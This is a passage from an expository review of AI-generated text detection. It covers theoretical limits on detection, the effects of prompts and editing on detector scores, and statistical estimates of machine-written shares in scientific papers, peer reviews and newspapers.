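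The theorem does not establish how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV will shrink as more advanced models imitate people better, and they support this with two experiments. In one, larger networks came closer to an artificial language whose probabilities were known exactly. In the other, the estimated distance between human web text and GPT-2 output was smaller for larger versions of the model. To make that estimate possible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Grouping hides most differences in word choice and can only make TV smaller, so a small distance between the grouped texts doesn't mean that the texts themselves are close.

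Both experiments also used models that had not been through post-training, so they are a poor guide to the assistants people use. Reinhart and colleagues found that larger models were no closer to human grammar. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reached a similar conclusion using 24 style features, including headings, punctuation and phrases such as "delve into". Among 13 existing models, size did not correlate significantly with how far these features departed from their rates in human text (0.21, p = 0.49), but with so few models, only a correlation above about 0.55 would have been significant.

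Mahapatra also concludes that post-training does not make the departures worse, because none of four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models differed significantly. This is weak evidence, because the average overuse of features rose in three of the four pairs, by 138%, 174% and 1,194%, and a test that cannot distinguish such increases from chance is too small to rule out an effect. Mahapatra's explanation is that assistants mostly write expository answers, whereas the human collection contains every kind of document. That is plausible for headings and lists, but it also means that some of the measured gap comes from differences between kinds of text.

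Mahapatra tested whether a different training objective would help by training four small models from scratch, three of them with a reward for spreading their predictions over more tokens. The paper recommends the strongest reward, but its results better support the weakest. The weakest reward brought the average feature rate to 0.96 times the human rate, compared with 0.63 without any reward, and raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 48 to 54. The strongest raised perplexity to 787. However, the average can be near 1 even when some features are far too common and others far too rare.

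Test results allow a more direct estimate of TV, because it must be at least as large as the difference between a detector's true and false positive rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 99.2% accurate in the test by Yuan and colleagues, averaged over the 15 models. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, this means a difference of about 98 percentage points, and so a TV of roughly 0.98 or more for that material. The near-perfect results of the best current detectors on other collections also imply a large TV. Some of that distance may come from topic or layout, and it describes how models write by default. But as of late 2026 there is no sign that ordinary machine text of a few hundred words is close to undetectable.

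### How far more text can help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but object to the pessimistic conclusion. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. Even if TV is small for one post, it grows towards 1 as the posts accumulate, provided that they are independent and all come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed at the order of

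(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, and raising the target AUROC from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles it. The two papers are compatible, since the limit applies equally to a hundred posts treated as one long text. They differ in how much text they assume a detector will have.

Sentences can play the same part as posts. Suppose that each sentence gets a score, that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the averages for human and machine sentences are 0.3 standard deviations apart. Adding up n independent scores multiplies the gap between the averages by n but the standard deviation only by √n, so the separation becomes 0.3√n:

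| Independent sentences | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC | Machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |

A hundred sentences give strong evidence of whether a machine wrote a text, though a single sentence gives almost none. Even with a hundred sentences, the detector misses a quarter of the machine texts at a strict threshold.

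Sentences in a real text are not independent, because they share a topic, a purpose and an author. If the scores of any two sentences have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred sentences carry only as much information as about nine independent ones, and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.74. Lengthening the text cannot raise the AUROC above 0.75, because the extra sentences repeat the same personal habits. New texts by the same person on other subjects would help with the effect of topic but not with that of the writer's style.

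Some machine-written sentences also show no sign that a machine wrote them. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, call these human-like spans and give "Thank you for your letter" as an example. They searched four collections for sentences that appeared in both the human and the machine texts, and found some in every collection. The shares were generally small, but exact matching misses sentences that a person could have written but that don't appear in the human texts.

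Wu and colleagues extended the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues to texts in which a share α of the sentences is human-like. For independent sentences, the number needed is multiplied by

1/(1 − α)²

If half the sentences are human-like, a detector needs four times as many sentences. In the example above, the average difference would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations, and the detector would need 400 sentences instead of 100 to reach an AUROC of 0.98. It needs even more when sentences depend on each other. Wu and colleagues assume that sentences depend on each other only within separate stretches of a text, so in their model more text always helps eventually. That assumption does not hold for a habit that runs through everything a person writes.

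The same analysis suggests a way to improve detectors. Wu and colleagues split a text into short stretches, score each one, remove a limited number that look almost certainly human, and score the rest again. They do this to every text because nobody knows in advance which are machine-written. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of human texts, the method raised an OpenAI detector's average detection rate for machine-written essays from 70% to 82%. RADAR gained only two points on essays and nothing on news articles.

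These detectors were trained on ChatGPT's writing, and the averages cover several other models. For essays by Claude, the OpenAI detector's share rose from 23% to 28%. Removing the human-like stretches helps when a detector has been trained to recognize what remains, but it cannot make up for a lack of training on an unfamiliar model's writing.

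## Checking texts that were specially prompted, edited or written jointly

A detector can fail on text from a model it normally recognises when people change the prompt or have the model revise human writing. Few studies of AI text use more than one prompt, so published accuracy figures are a poor guide to either case.

### Why the prompt matters

A model predicts each token from the text before it, including the prompt, so naming a genre or an audience, or supplying three sample texts, changes the probabilities at every step. A detection rate is therefore an average over the prompts the tester chose. Suppose a detector catches 95% of texts from plain prompts but only 40% of texts from prompts that assign the model a role. If nine in ten test texts come from plain prompts, the published rate will be 89.5%, but a teacher whose students all assign the model a role will catch only 40% of the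 generated texts.

The signals most directly tied to the request should change first. Asking for a diary brings in "I" and the past tense, and asking for a briefing note brings in headings and lists, so word counts and formatting change at once. Perplexity can change just as quickly, because an odd subject is predictable given the prompt, which the detector doesn't have. Constructions such as participial clauses should change less, since people seldom mention them in a prompt and post-training has made models use them habitually in many kinds of text.

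### Asking for another kind of text

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested how far ChatGPT-3.5 adapts its grammar to the genre. They collected its texts in November 2023, so the results are out of date for current models. The human texts were 50 student essays and the openings of 50 Wikipedia articles. ChatGPT wrote on the same topics under two sets of prompts. One set simply asked for a college argumentative essay or a Wikipedia article. The other asked it to pretend to be a college student, or to write an encyclopedia page, and requested 1,000 words.

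The researchers counted 27 common function words, such as "the", "not" and "that", and looked for the combinations on which the texts differed most. Human essays and encyclopedia entries differed strongly on the main combination. ChatGPT's essays and entries differed less on it under the plain prompts, and were indistinguishable on it under the second set of prompts. Telling the model to be a student evidently did not make its essays more like a student's. The role may not have caused the change, because the second set also asked for a fixed length, and its texts averaged 924 words instead of 672.

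Dentella and colleagues examined word classes only for the second set. ChatGPT used more nouns, nominalisations and adjectives before nouns than people did, and fewer adverbs, passives and past-tense verbs. Its 50 most frequent words included 18 content words, the highest-ranked being "ethical" in 19th place. The top 50 in the human texts included two, "people" and "other".

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* covers seven newer open models and five registers: conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to guides, stories and news. Each prompt described a specific situation, such as the speakers' ages and the topics of a conversation, without including any of the human text. The researchers measured Biber's 67 features in 600 texts per register, each cut to about 400 tokens. They then compared whole collections with a measure called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

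distance = average similarity of two human texts + average similarity of two machine texts − 2 × average similarity of a human and a machine text

If the three averages were 0.60, 0.64 and 0.55, the distance would be 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.14. Two random samples of human texts were seldom more than about 0.0025 apart. No model's texts were that close to the human texts in any register.

Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually brought the generated text only slightly closer to human text. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories and news were far from human text at first and moved much closer. For conversations, one example helped this model more than two or three did. Rewording the conversation prompt in four ways changed the models' distances from human text, especially for small models, but did not change how the models ranked.

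The overall distance doesn't show which constructions the examples corrected. Apart from the participial clauses and nominalisations mentioned earlier, the models used longer words than people in all five registers. With a few exceptions in stories, they also used more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs. Their conversations read more like informational writing than real conversations do. In tests by Reinhart and colleagues, models still overused participial clauses and nominalisations even when the prompt included 500 words of human text. Ordinary prompting seems to change these patterns only partly.

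The study also gives a reason to train a separate detector for each register. A logistic regression on the 67 features was 92 to 99% accurate when trained and tested on one register, but 88% accurate when a single model covered all five.

### One task, three briefs, four scores

In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) measured how the prompt affects the scores of Russian texts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra each completed 45 writing tasks, which covered analyses, commercial copy and web pages designed to rank well in search engines. Each model did every task twice under each of three briefs: a neutral one, one with strict editorial rules, and one that asked it to avoid typical features of machine text. One text was missing, which left 1,079. Each comparison kept the model and task the same, so only the brief and chance could change the score.

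Kirichenko scored the texts in four ways. A style index added up counted features with weights fixed in advance. A logistic regression learned its own weights for the same kind of features. The third score was log-perplexity under an open Russian model, and the fourth was the median of three ratings by a model judge. These are the average changes from the neutral brief:

| Score | Brief to avoid machine features | Strict editorial brief |
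|---|---|---|
| Style index, 0–100 | −1.77 (less machine-like) | +3.28 (more machine-like) |
| Classifier's probability of machine text | −0.09 (less) | +0.05 (more) |
| Log-perplexity | +0.11 (less) | +0.01 (no reliable change) |
| Model judge, 0–100 | +0.52 (more) | +0.51 (not reliable after correction for two tests) |

When the brief was to avoid machine features, three scores moved towards human text and the judge's score moved towards machine text. All four changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's change is the least convincing, because its three ratings of the same text differed by almost five points on average and 86% of its scores fell on two values. The first two scores share their features, so they are not independent evidence. The classifier's comparison covers only the web pages. Kirichenko also developed the style index, and discloses this.

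Formatting explains much of the disagreement. Changes in formatting lowered the style index by 3.44 points, while the remaining features raised it by 1.67. The models had apparently dropped visible structure without making their wording look more human. When Kirichenko removed the structural features, the index rose by 2.03 instead of falling, and the classifier showed no reliable change. Log-perplexity does not use those features, and its increase corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 12%.

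Models wrote all of these texts, so any verdict of "human" is wrong, and Kirichenko goes too far in concluding that it makes little sense to ask which detector is right. Shifts this small change the verdict only for texts already near the threshold. But the strict brief raises a concern for anyone who tests professional writing. If house rules make a model's text score as more machine-like, they may do the same to a person's, although no human in the study wrote under such a brief.

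The study also included 803 human texts from before 2022. No source supplied both human and machine texts, so a text's source revealed which kind it was. A classifier that received only the name of the source had a median AUROC of 1.000, slightly above the 0.997 of the classifier with 22 style features. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the source-name classifier typically flagged every human text from a source outside its training data. AUROC measures only how texts are ranked, so if machine texts score 0.99 and the new human texts score 0.7, it is perfect even though every score is above the threshold. The style classifier flagged 31% of human texts in the test that left the search-oriented pages out of its training.

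Changing only the formatting reversed the verdict on one text by Nemotron. The program that prepared the texts had treated its bold lines as headings. After Kirichenko removed the emphasis markers, all 14,485 characters of the cleaned text stayed the same, but the program counted those lines as ordinary prose, and its count of bold passages fell from 76 to zero. All six versions of the classifier that applied to this text had given it at least a 97% probability of being machine-written, and afterward gave it at most 23%. This was an extreme case. Across 60 documents, changing the markup reversed only about 2% of verdicts on average.

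### What editing does to a person's grammar

When a model works from a person's text, that text limits its wording. Kirichenko describes CoAT, a collection of Russian texts in which detection was 99% accurate for freely generated texts, 77% for paraphrases and 62% for machine translations. Different models produced the three types, so the task may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

Even so, a model can change a good deal of the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it. The heavier users' essays had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than the essays of people without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the difference may partly reflect heavier use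 by people who already write impersonally.

A second experiment avoids this problem. It used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The students typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. Given a general instruction to improve the essay, the models increased adjectives by 57 to 90% and cut pronouns by 40 to 60%.

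An instruction to make only minimal edits did little to restrain the models, which still used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. At those rates, a draft with 30 adjectives and 40 pronouns would end up, at the same length, with 42 to 56 adjectives and 18 to 28 pronouns. The figures may be inflated because the expert comments often asked for changes of substance, which are hard to make with minimal edits. But the students had the same comments and kept their grammatical style. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct grammar, removed the "perhaps" from one student's conclusion that America was not ready for self-driving cars.

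These changes bring a person's essay closer to the noun-heavy, impersonal style of generated text, even though the word statistics of edited and generated text differ. A student who asked for a proofread may therefore hand in an essay with the grammatical profile of a generated one. The rise in nouns and adjectives is another reason to doubt the fall in content words that Shan and colleagues report. The evidence comes from argumentative essays, where people often write "I". Lab reports contain fewer pronouns, so editing one would remove fewer.

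### Separate passages and shared sentences

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, distinguish two ways a document can mix human and machine writing. If a person writes one paragraph and a model the next, each word has one author, and a detector can look for the boundary. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, the person's ideas remain in every sentence even when the model has replaced every word, so it makes no sense to label single words as human or machine.

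When human and generated text are in separate passages, a detector can score one segment at a time. If it scored the whole document at once, a few generated paragraphs in a long human report could have little effect on the average. Pangram's commercial detector has scored long documents by segment since version 3.0, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. But each segment provides less evidence than the whole document and adds another chance of error. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human segments and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one segment in 18% of human documents with 20 segments.

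Real collaboration between a person and a model often leaves no single-author passages long enough to be useful for detection. Kirichenko cites a study of 1,445 jointly written texts. In almost half of them, the passages by one author averaged three sentences or fewer. The best method for identifying who wrote which part scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*GPT Editors, Not Authors* (DeHaan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for breaks in style within scientific preprints to find out whether researchers use models to write passages or to edit. A sudden break suggests that a passage was written separately. An unbroken style is harder to interpret, because a model may have edited the whole paper or written all of it, or one person may have written it alone.

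### Estimating how much a model changed

EditLens is meant for the second kind of mixture, in which a person and a model both contribute to every sentence. Thai and colleagues had models edit human texts using prompts drawn from a set of 303, and measured how much each edited text differed from its original. They then trained a language model to predict that difference from the edited text alone. EditLens therefore estimates how much a model changed a text, whereas a yes-or-no detector estimates the probability that the text is machine-generated.

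The original is missing when someone uses the detector, so the best possible prediction is an average over all the originals that could have led to this text:

best score = expected distance between original and edited text, given the edited text

This makes a score in the middle ambiguous. Suppose half the texts with certain features are untouched, with a distance of 0, and a model generated the other half in full, with a distance of 1. The best score for each text is 0.5, even though none of them is a partly edited text.

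The amount of editing also depends on how one measures it. Shan and colleagues divide the number of words an editor inserted, deleted or replaced by the number in the longer version. Changing "approved" to "backed" in "The council approved the flood barrier" gives 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. One version of EditLens was trained on the distance in meaning between the two texts, which for this change would be close to zero, and another on the share of phrases in the edited text that resemble a phrase in the original. Cutting the second half of an essay scores 0.5 on the word measure but registers as no editing on the phrase measure, because everything left was in the original.

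Thai and colleagues tested the detectors on human, edited and generated texts, and chose a separate threshold for each of two questions. These are the accuracies, with EditLens in the version trained on distance in meaning:

| Detector | Did a model touch the text at all? | Did a model generate all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 93.8% (threshold 0.039) | 96.4% (threshold 0.960) |
| Pangram, earlier yes-or-no version | 80.7% | 92.3% |
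| Fast-DetectGPT | 69.1% | 90.6% |

The same EditLens score works for both questions, but only with thresholds almost at opposite ends of the scale. Pangram's scores nearly always lay close to 0 or 1, so moving its threshold would change few results. On the first question, Fast-DetectGPT barely beat the 68.6% accuracy of flagging every text. The published accuracies for Binoculars, 68.6% and 31.4%, are exactly what flagging every text would give on the two questions, so they probably reflect a badly chosen threshold rather than what Binoculars can do.

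Several of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, and the test material resembled EditLens's training data. *SnapJudge* independently tested two versions of EditLens on four collections of edited text. Their scores had average rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.56 with the measured degree of editing. Scores this accurate can sort essays roughly by how much a model changed them, but the score for any single essay can be well off.

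*MixDetect* estimates how much a model has edited each word and can combine these estimates into a total for the text. The total rises when a model edits the text again, falls when a person revises generated text, and stays almost the same when one person edits another's writing. The last result matters most for fairness, because a professional editor's corrections should not be counted as a model's.

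Since version 3.0, Pangram's EditLens-based detector has sorted texts into four levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. These levels suit a school that permits proofreading but forbids generated essays, though the school still has to decide which level breaks its rules. Uncertainty about how much editing should count also partly explains why the model judges scored lower on edited text.

Kirichenko cites an experiment in which 81 people revised machine text to sound like themselves. Their revisions moved towards each person's own style but stayed closer to the model's style than to the person's unaided writing. Rewriting machine text or training a model on human style can lower detection rates.

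### What to record and retest

Anyone who tests a detector should record the full prompt, including any role, audience, length or sample texts, because differently worded requests for the same essay can produce different grammar. A school could start with the assignment alone as the prompt, add one or two prompts that its students use, and report the detection rate for each prompt separately.

For edited texts, the tester needs to save the original, measure how much the text changed, and name the formula used. The editing instruction alone is not enough to establish the amount of change, as the "minimal" edits of the student essays show. The test should include texts with corrected grammar, thorough revisions and full rewrites, and the school should decide beforehand which of these it wants the detector to flag.

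Passage length affects false positives as well as detection. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* treats Biber's features as stable from about 400 tokens, and Dentella and colleagues regarded ChatGPT's 672-word average as near the lower limit for stylometry. A threshold chosen on 1,000-word essays therefore needs retesting before it is used on 150-word exam answers. Texts written without AI have no prompt to vary, so the school can test false positives by length and kind of text alone. It should also record the version of the software that extracts and cleans the texts, and repeat the test when that software changes.

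## Estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written

Estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written is easier than judging whether a single text is, because chance differences between texts largely cancel out in an average.

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) projected from earlier years that the word "these" would appear in 33% of the biomedical abstracts published in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Finding "these" in a single abstract is very weak evidence that a language model was used, since a third of abstracts would contain it anyway. But in 10,000 abstracts the standard error of the 50% is only half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain a gap of 17 points. The count still can't show which abstracts were written with a language model, because about 33 of every 50 that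 contain the word would have had it anyway.

A larger collection reduces only the random error. If the projected 33% is wrong, a million abstracts will give a very precise wrong answer.

### Excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared recorded deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They used 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it in each year and extended the trend from 2021 and 2022:

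expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 10.5% in 2022, continuing that rise gives an expected share of 11.5% in 2024. If the word actually appeared in 16% of abstracts that year, the gap is 4.5 percentage points. For words that were already becoming rarer, the calculation uses the 2022 share unchanged, which keeps the gap small. It leaves out 2023 because language models might already have affected that year's abstracts.

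"Potential" was 5.2 points above its expected share. If language models caused the whole excess, at least 5.2% of abstracts had gone through one. This is a lower bound because

gap = machine-assisted share × (word's rate in assisted texts − word's rate in human texts)

and the difference in brackets cannot exceed 1. If models raised the chance of "potential" by only 30 points, the assisted share would be 5.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 17%.

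Counting several words together raises the lower bound. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set of 291 rare markers and found a gap of 13.6 percentage points. A separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "notably", gave a gap of 13.4 points. They averaged the two and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. For comparison, four words related to COVID-19 had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

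A new research topic is unlikely to explain the excess words of 2024. During the pandemic, almost all the excess words were about its subject matter, such as "respiratory", while almost all of those in 2024 were style words, two-thirds of them verbs. However, the method cannot distinguish an author who used a model from one who picked up words common in model output through reading.

Comparisons between groups are less reliable than the overall figure. The gap was about 5 percentage points for the United Kingdom and 20 for China and South Korea, but Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers might use models just as often and be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words.

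### From a lower bound to an estimate

The update by Holzwarth and colleagues gives much higher figures. An abstract that would have contained "these" anyway cannot add to the excess, so they divide the gap by the share of abstracts that would not have contained it:

machine-assisted share ≥ (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

For the word "these", the bound is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%. The bound would equal the true share if every assisted text contained the word. No single word is that common, so the researchers count texts with at least one word from a list, and choose the list that gives the highest bound without too much random error. Nearly every assisted text contains a word from that list, so they treat the bound as an estimate of the true share.

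They applied this to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025:

| Estimated share with signs of a language model | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% is the share of papers in which a model wrote or edited any part, not the share written entirely by models. For random 255-word passages from December 2025, the figure was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

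Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation used known human word rates, while with real data researchers have to project those rates three years ahead. When nearly every human text already contains a marker, a small error in the projection changes the estimate a lot. In their comparison of countries, the markers appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If the human rate had stayed at 83%, the formula would give an assisted share of 71%. If the human rate had risen to 90% because people adopted some of the words themselves, it would give 50%.

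Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but expect people's own vocabulary to change more slowly than models' direct edits change the papers. They also cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. The survey makes a high figure plausible but cannot confirm 89%.

### Mixing known human and machine rates

The excess-word method needs years of earlier text but no samples of machine writing. A mixture estimate needs samples of both. Suppose a marker appears in 10% of human sentences and 40% of machine sentences. If a fifth of the sentences in a collection are machine-written, the marker will appear in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% of them. The same equation can be solved for the share:

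machine share = (observed rate − human rate) ÷ (machine rate − human rate)

The answer depends heavily on the two reference rates:

| Human rate | Machine rate | Observed rate | Implied machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 16% | 40% |
| 13% | 40% | 16% | 11% |

If newer models use the marker in only 25% of sentences, the same 16% means twice as much machine text as first estimated. If instead people have picked up the word and now use it in 13% of their sentences, the original estimate falls by about half.

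Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used many markers at once to study peer reviews at conferences on artificial intelligence. They collected reviews written before ChatGPT and gave a language model the reviewers' instructions and the papers to produce machine reviews. From the adjectives present and absent in each sentence, they calculated its probability under the human word rates, P, and under the machine rates, Q. They then chose the machine share α that made the whole collection most probable, by maximising

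Σ log((1 − α) × P(sentence) + α × Q(sentence))

On mixtures with a known machine share, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. In reviews submitted after ChatGPT's release, a model had produced or substantially changed an estimated 6.5% of sentences at CoRL, 9.1% at NeurIPS, 10.6% at ICLR and 16.9% at EMNLP. The estimates for reviews from before ChatGPT at the first three conferences were 1.6 to 2.4%, which shows roughly how much of each later figure could be error. Reviews for Nature journals showed no significant increase.

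These figures are shares of text, so 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten generated everything or that many reviewers generated a few sentences each. Using ChatGPT only to correct spelling and grammar barely raised the estimate. Text that it expanded from a reviewer's outline did count as machine-written, even though the points were the reviewer's own.

The test mixtures used the same kind of machine text as the reference rates, so testing on them could not reveal a wrong assumption about which models and prompts people use. Holzwarth and colleagues compare two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated machine shares of 35% and 18%.

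### How long a marker word lasts

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked how often words appeared in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant", which had attracted less attention, continued to rise. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, continued to fall.

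Geng and Trotta think that authors started avoiding words with a bad reputation, because the decline began before GPT-4o came out in May. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes the same sudden changes and notes that overall signs of language models kept increasing through 2024. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* favours the explanation that newer models stopped producing some of the words. Both explanations can be true, since the timing suggests that authors caused the first drop, and Rudnicka and Juzek found that the models' vocabulary also changed.

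A list of markers goes out of date quickly. In the CHI papers, 11 of 17 published markers had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but by 2026 only six were still at least twice as common as before ChatGPT. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, so relying on that word alone would make it look as if authors had stopped using language models.

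A newer marker is the phrase "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, compared papers on language technology from 2019 and 2026, and had three OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. These are the rates per 1,000 words:

| Source | "Rather than" |
|---|---|
| Published papers, 2019 | 0.13 |
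| Published papers, 2026 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, from 2026 abstracts | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, from 2026 abstracts | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol, from 2026 abstracts | 2.24 |

With these rates, the mixture equation gives very different estimates depending on which model is assumed to be the source. The share of machine text in the 2026 papers would be about 41% with GPT-6-sol and about 52% with GPT-5.6-sol. With GPT-4o it would be almost 600%, which is impossible, so GPT-4o cannot be the main source of the phrase. Even the plausible figures are only illustrations, because many researchers use models to edit their drafts, and an edited draft may contain the phrase less often than a paper the model wrote in full.

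Geng and Trotta recommend measuring common words, including those that models use less than people do. Authors are less likely to notice and remove such words. Words that occur together are also informative. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), the share of papers with "delve" that also contained "underscore" rose from 1.3% in 2022 to 59.3% in 2024. One word can become fashionable by itself, but so many authors adopting the same pair within two years suggests a shared source. This doesn't prove that a model wrote any particular paper. Researchers who use a model for other work may pick up its habits, according to *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024).

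### Separating language models from other changes

Writing also changes for reasons unrelated to language models. In the 14,262 papers of the CHI study, average word length hardly changed until 2020, then began rising around 2021 or 2022. But authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. CHI also abolished page limits in 2021 and has grown rapidly since. Projecting the earlier trend forward and attributing every departure from it to language models would therefore exaggerate their effect.

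The study found no general homogenization. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, lexical diversity within papers rose by 18.9% on a measure that adjusts for length, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. The researchers also measured the share of four-word sequences that appeared in more than one paper. It averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The increase was small, and its timing makes language models an unlikely cause, since it began before ChatGPT was released and disappeared in the year when authors had probably used models most.

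An earlier version of that measurement showed a false trend because it counted the publisher's copyright notice as part of the papers, and the notice appeared much more often in some years' files than in others. Kobak and colleagues had a similar problem with PubMed, so they removed publishers' names, copyright lines and other stray text from about 287,000 abstracts.

Changes in topic need a different remedy. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared over 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT. About 13% of the words in the shared vocabulary had changed significantly in frequency. Some changes reflected what researchers were studying, such as the rise of "prompt". In others, a formal word became more common relative to a plain one, as "utilize" did relative to "use".

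To separate the two, they had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, which changed the style but kept the topic. The words that changed most in both comparisons were almost all general vocabulary, so language models probably explain much of the change in style. But function words such as "the" and "of" became more common in the later papers and less common in the rewritten passages, so the kind of editing they tested did not cause that change.

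The rewritten passages also had lower lexical diversity than the originals, whereas lexical diversity rose in the CHI papers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-3.5 rewrote the passages, while researchers writing the latest CHI papers had access to newer models and could revise the output.

Miletić and Falk also tested how well 24 features could predict which period a five-sentence paragraph came from. The AUROC was only 0.65, partly because many later paragraphs were written without a model's help. But the result also shows that a clear change across a field may reveal little about one paragraph.

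### Correcting a detector's count

A detector's flag can replace the marker word in the mixture equation. The human rate is then the false positive rate, and the machine rate is the true positive rate:

share = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The classifier of Reinhart and colleagues flagged 95.8% of machine texts and 9.8% of human ones. If it flags 2,700 of the editor's 10,000 submissions, the estimated machine-written share is (27 − 9.8) ÷ (95.8 − 9.8) = 20%. By that estimate, about 2,000 submissions are machine-written and nearly 800 of the flags are false.

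The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the detector flags a smaller share of texts than its false positive rate, the result is negative, and researchers usually set it to zero. The two error rates are themselves estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that finds similar review comments. To account for the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different error rates and samples of papers, then uses the spread of the results as a confidence interval.

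Researchers can measure the false positive rate by running the detector on similar texts from before ChatGPT. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) does this with arXiv papers from 2020 to 2022. The true positive rate is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent papers are machine-written, so the study assumes its detector misses almost no machine-written papers. If a detector catches only 60% of the machine texts, a true share of 10% will look like 6%, even after the correction for false positives. The underestimate is larger for edited text, which many detectors often miss.

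The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled a whole essay as AI, but counting "mixed" labels produced many more false positives. For GPTZero, including those labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false positive rate about tenfold. A researcher who counts mixed texts in the collection therefore needs to correct the estimate with a false positive rate that also counts mixed labels.

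Even a perfect detector measures only the texts it is given, so *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* starts with a random sample from a defined population of web pages. Its statistical model estimates the detector's error rates and the share of machine-written text together, so the reported interval accounts for both detector errors and sampling variation.

### Counting articles in American newspapers

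Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025 (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%. Several of the researchers work for Pangram Labs.

False positives can explain very little of the total. At the 0.08% false positive rate that Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be false. False positives matter more where flags are rare. Pangram flagged only 0.7% of news articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, so at the same error rate about one flag in nine would be false. It flagged 4.5% of the three papers' opinion articles.

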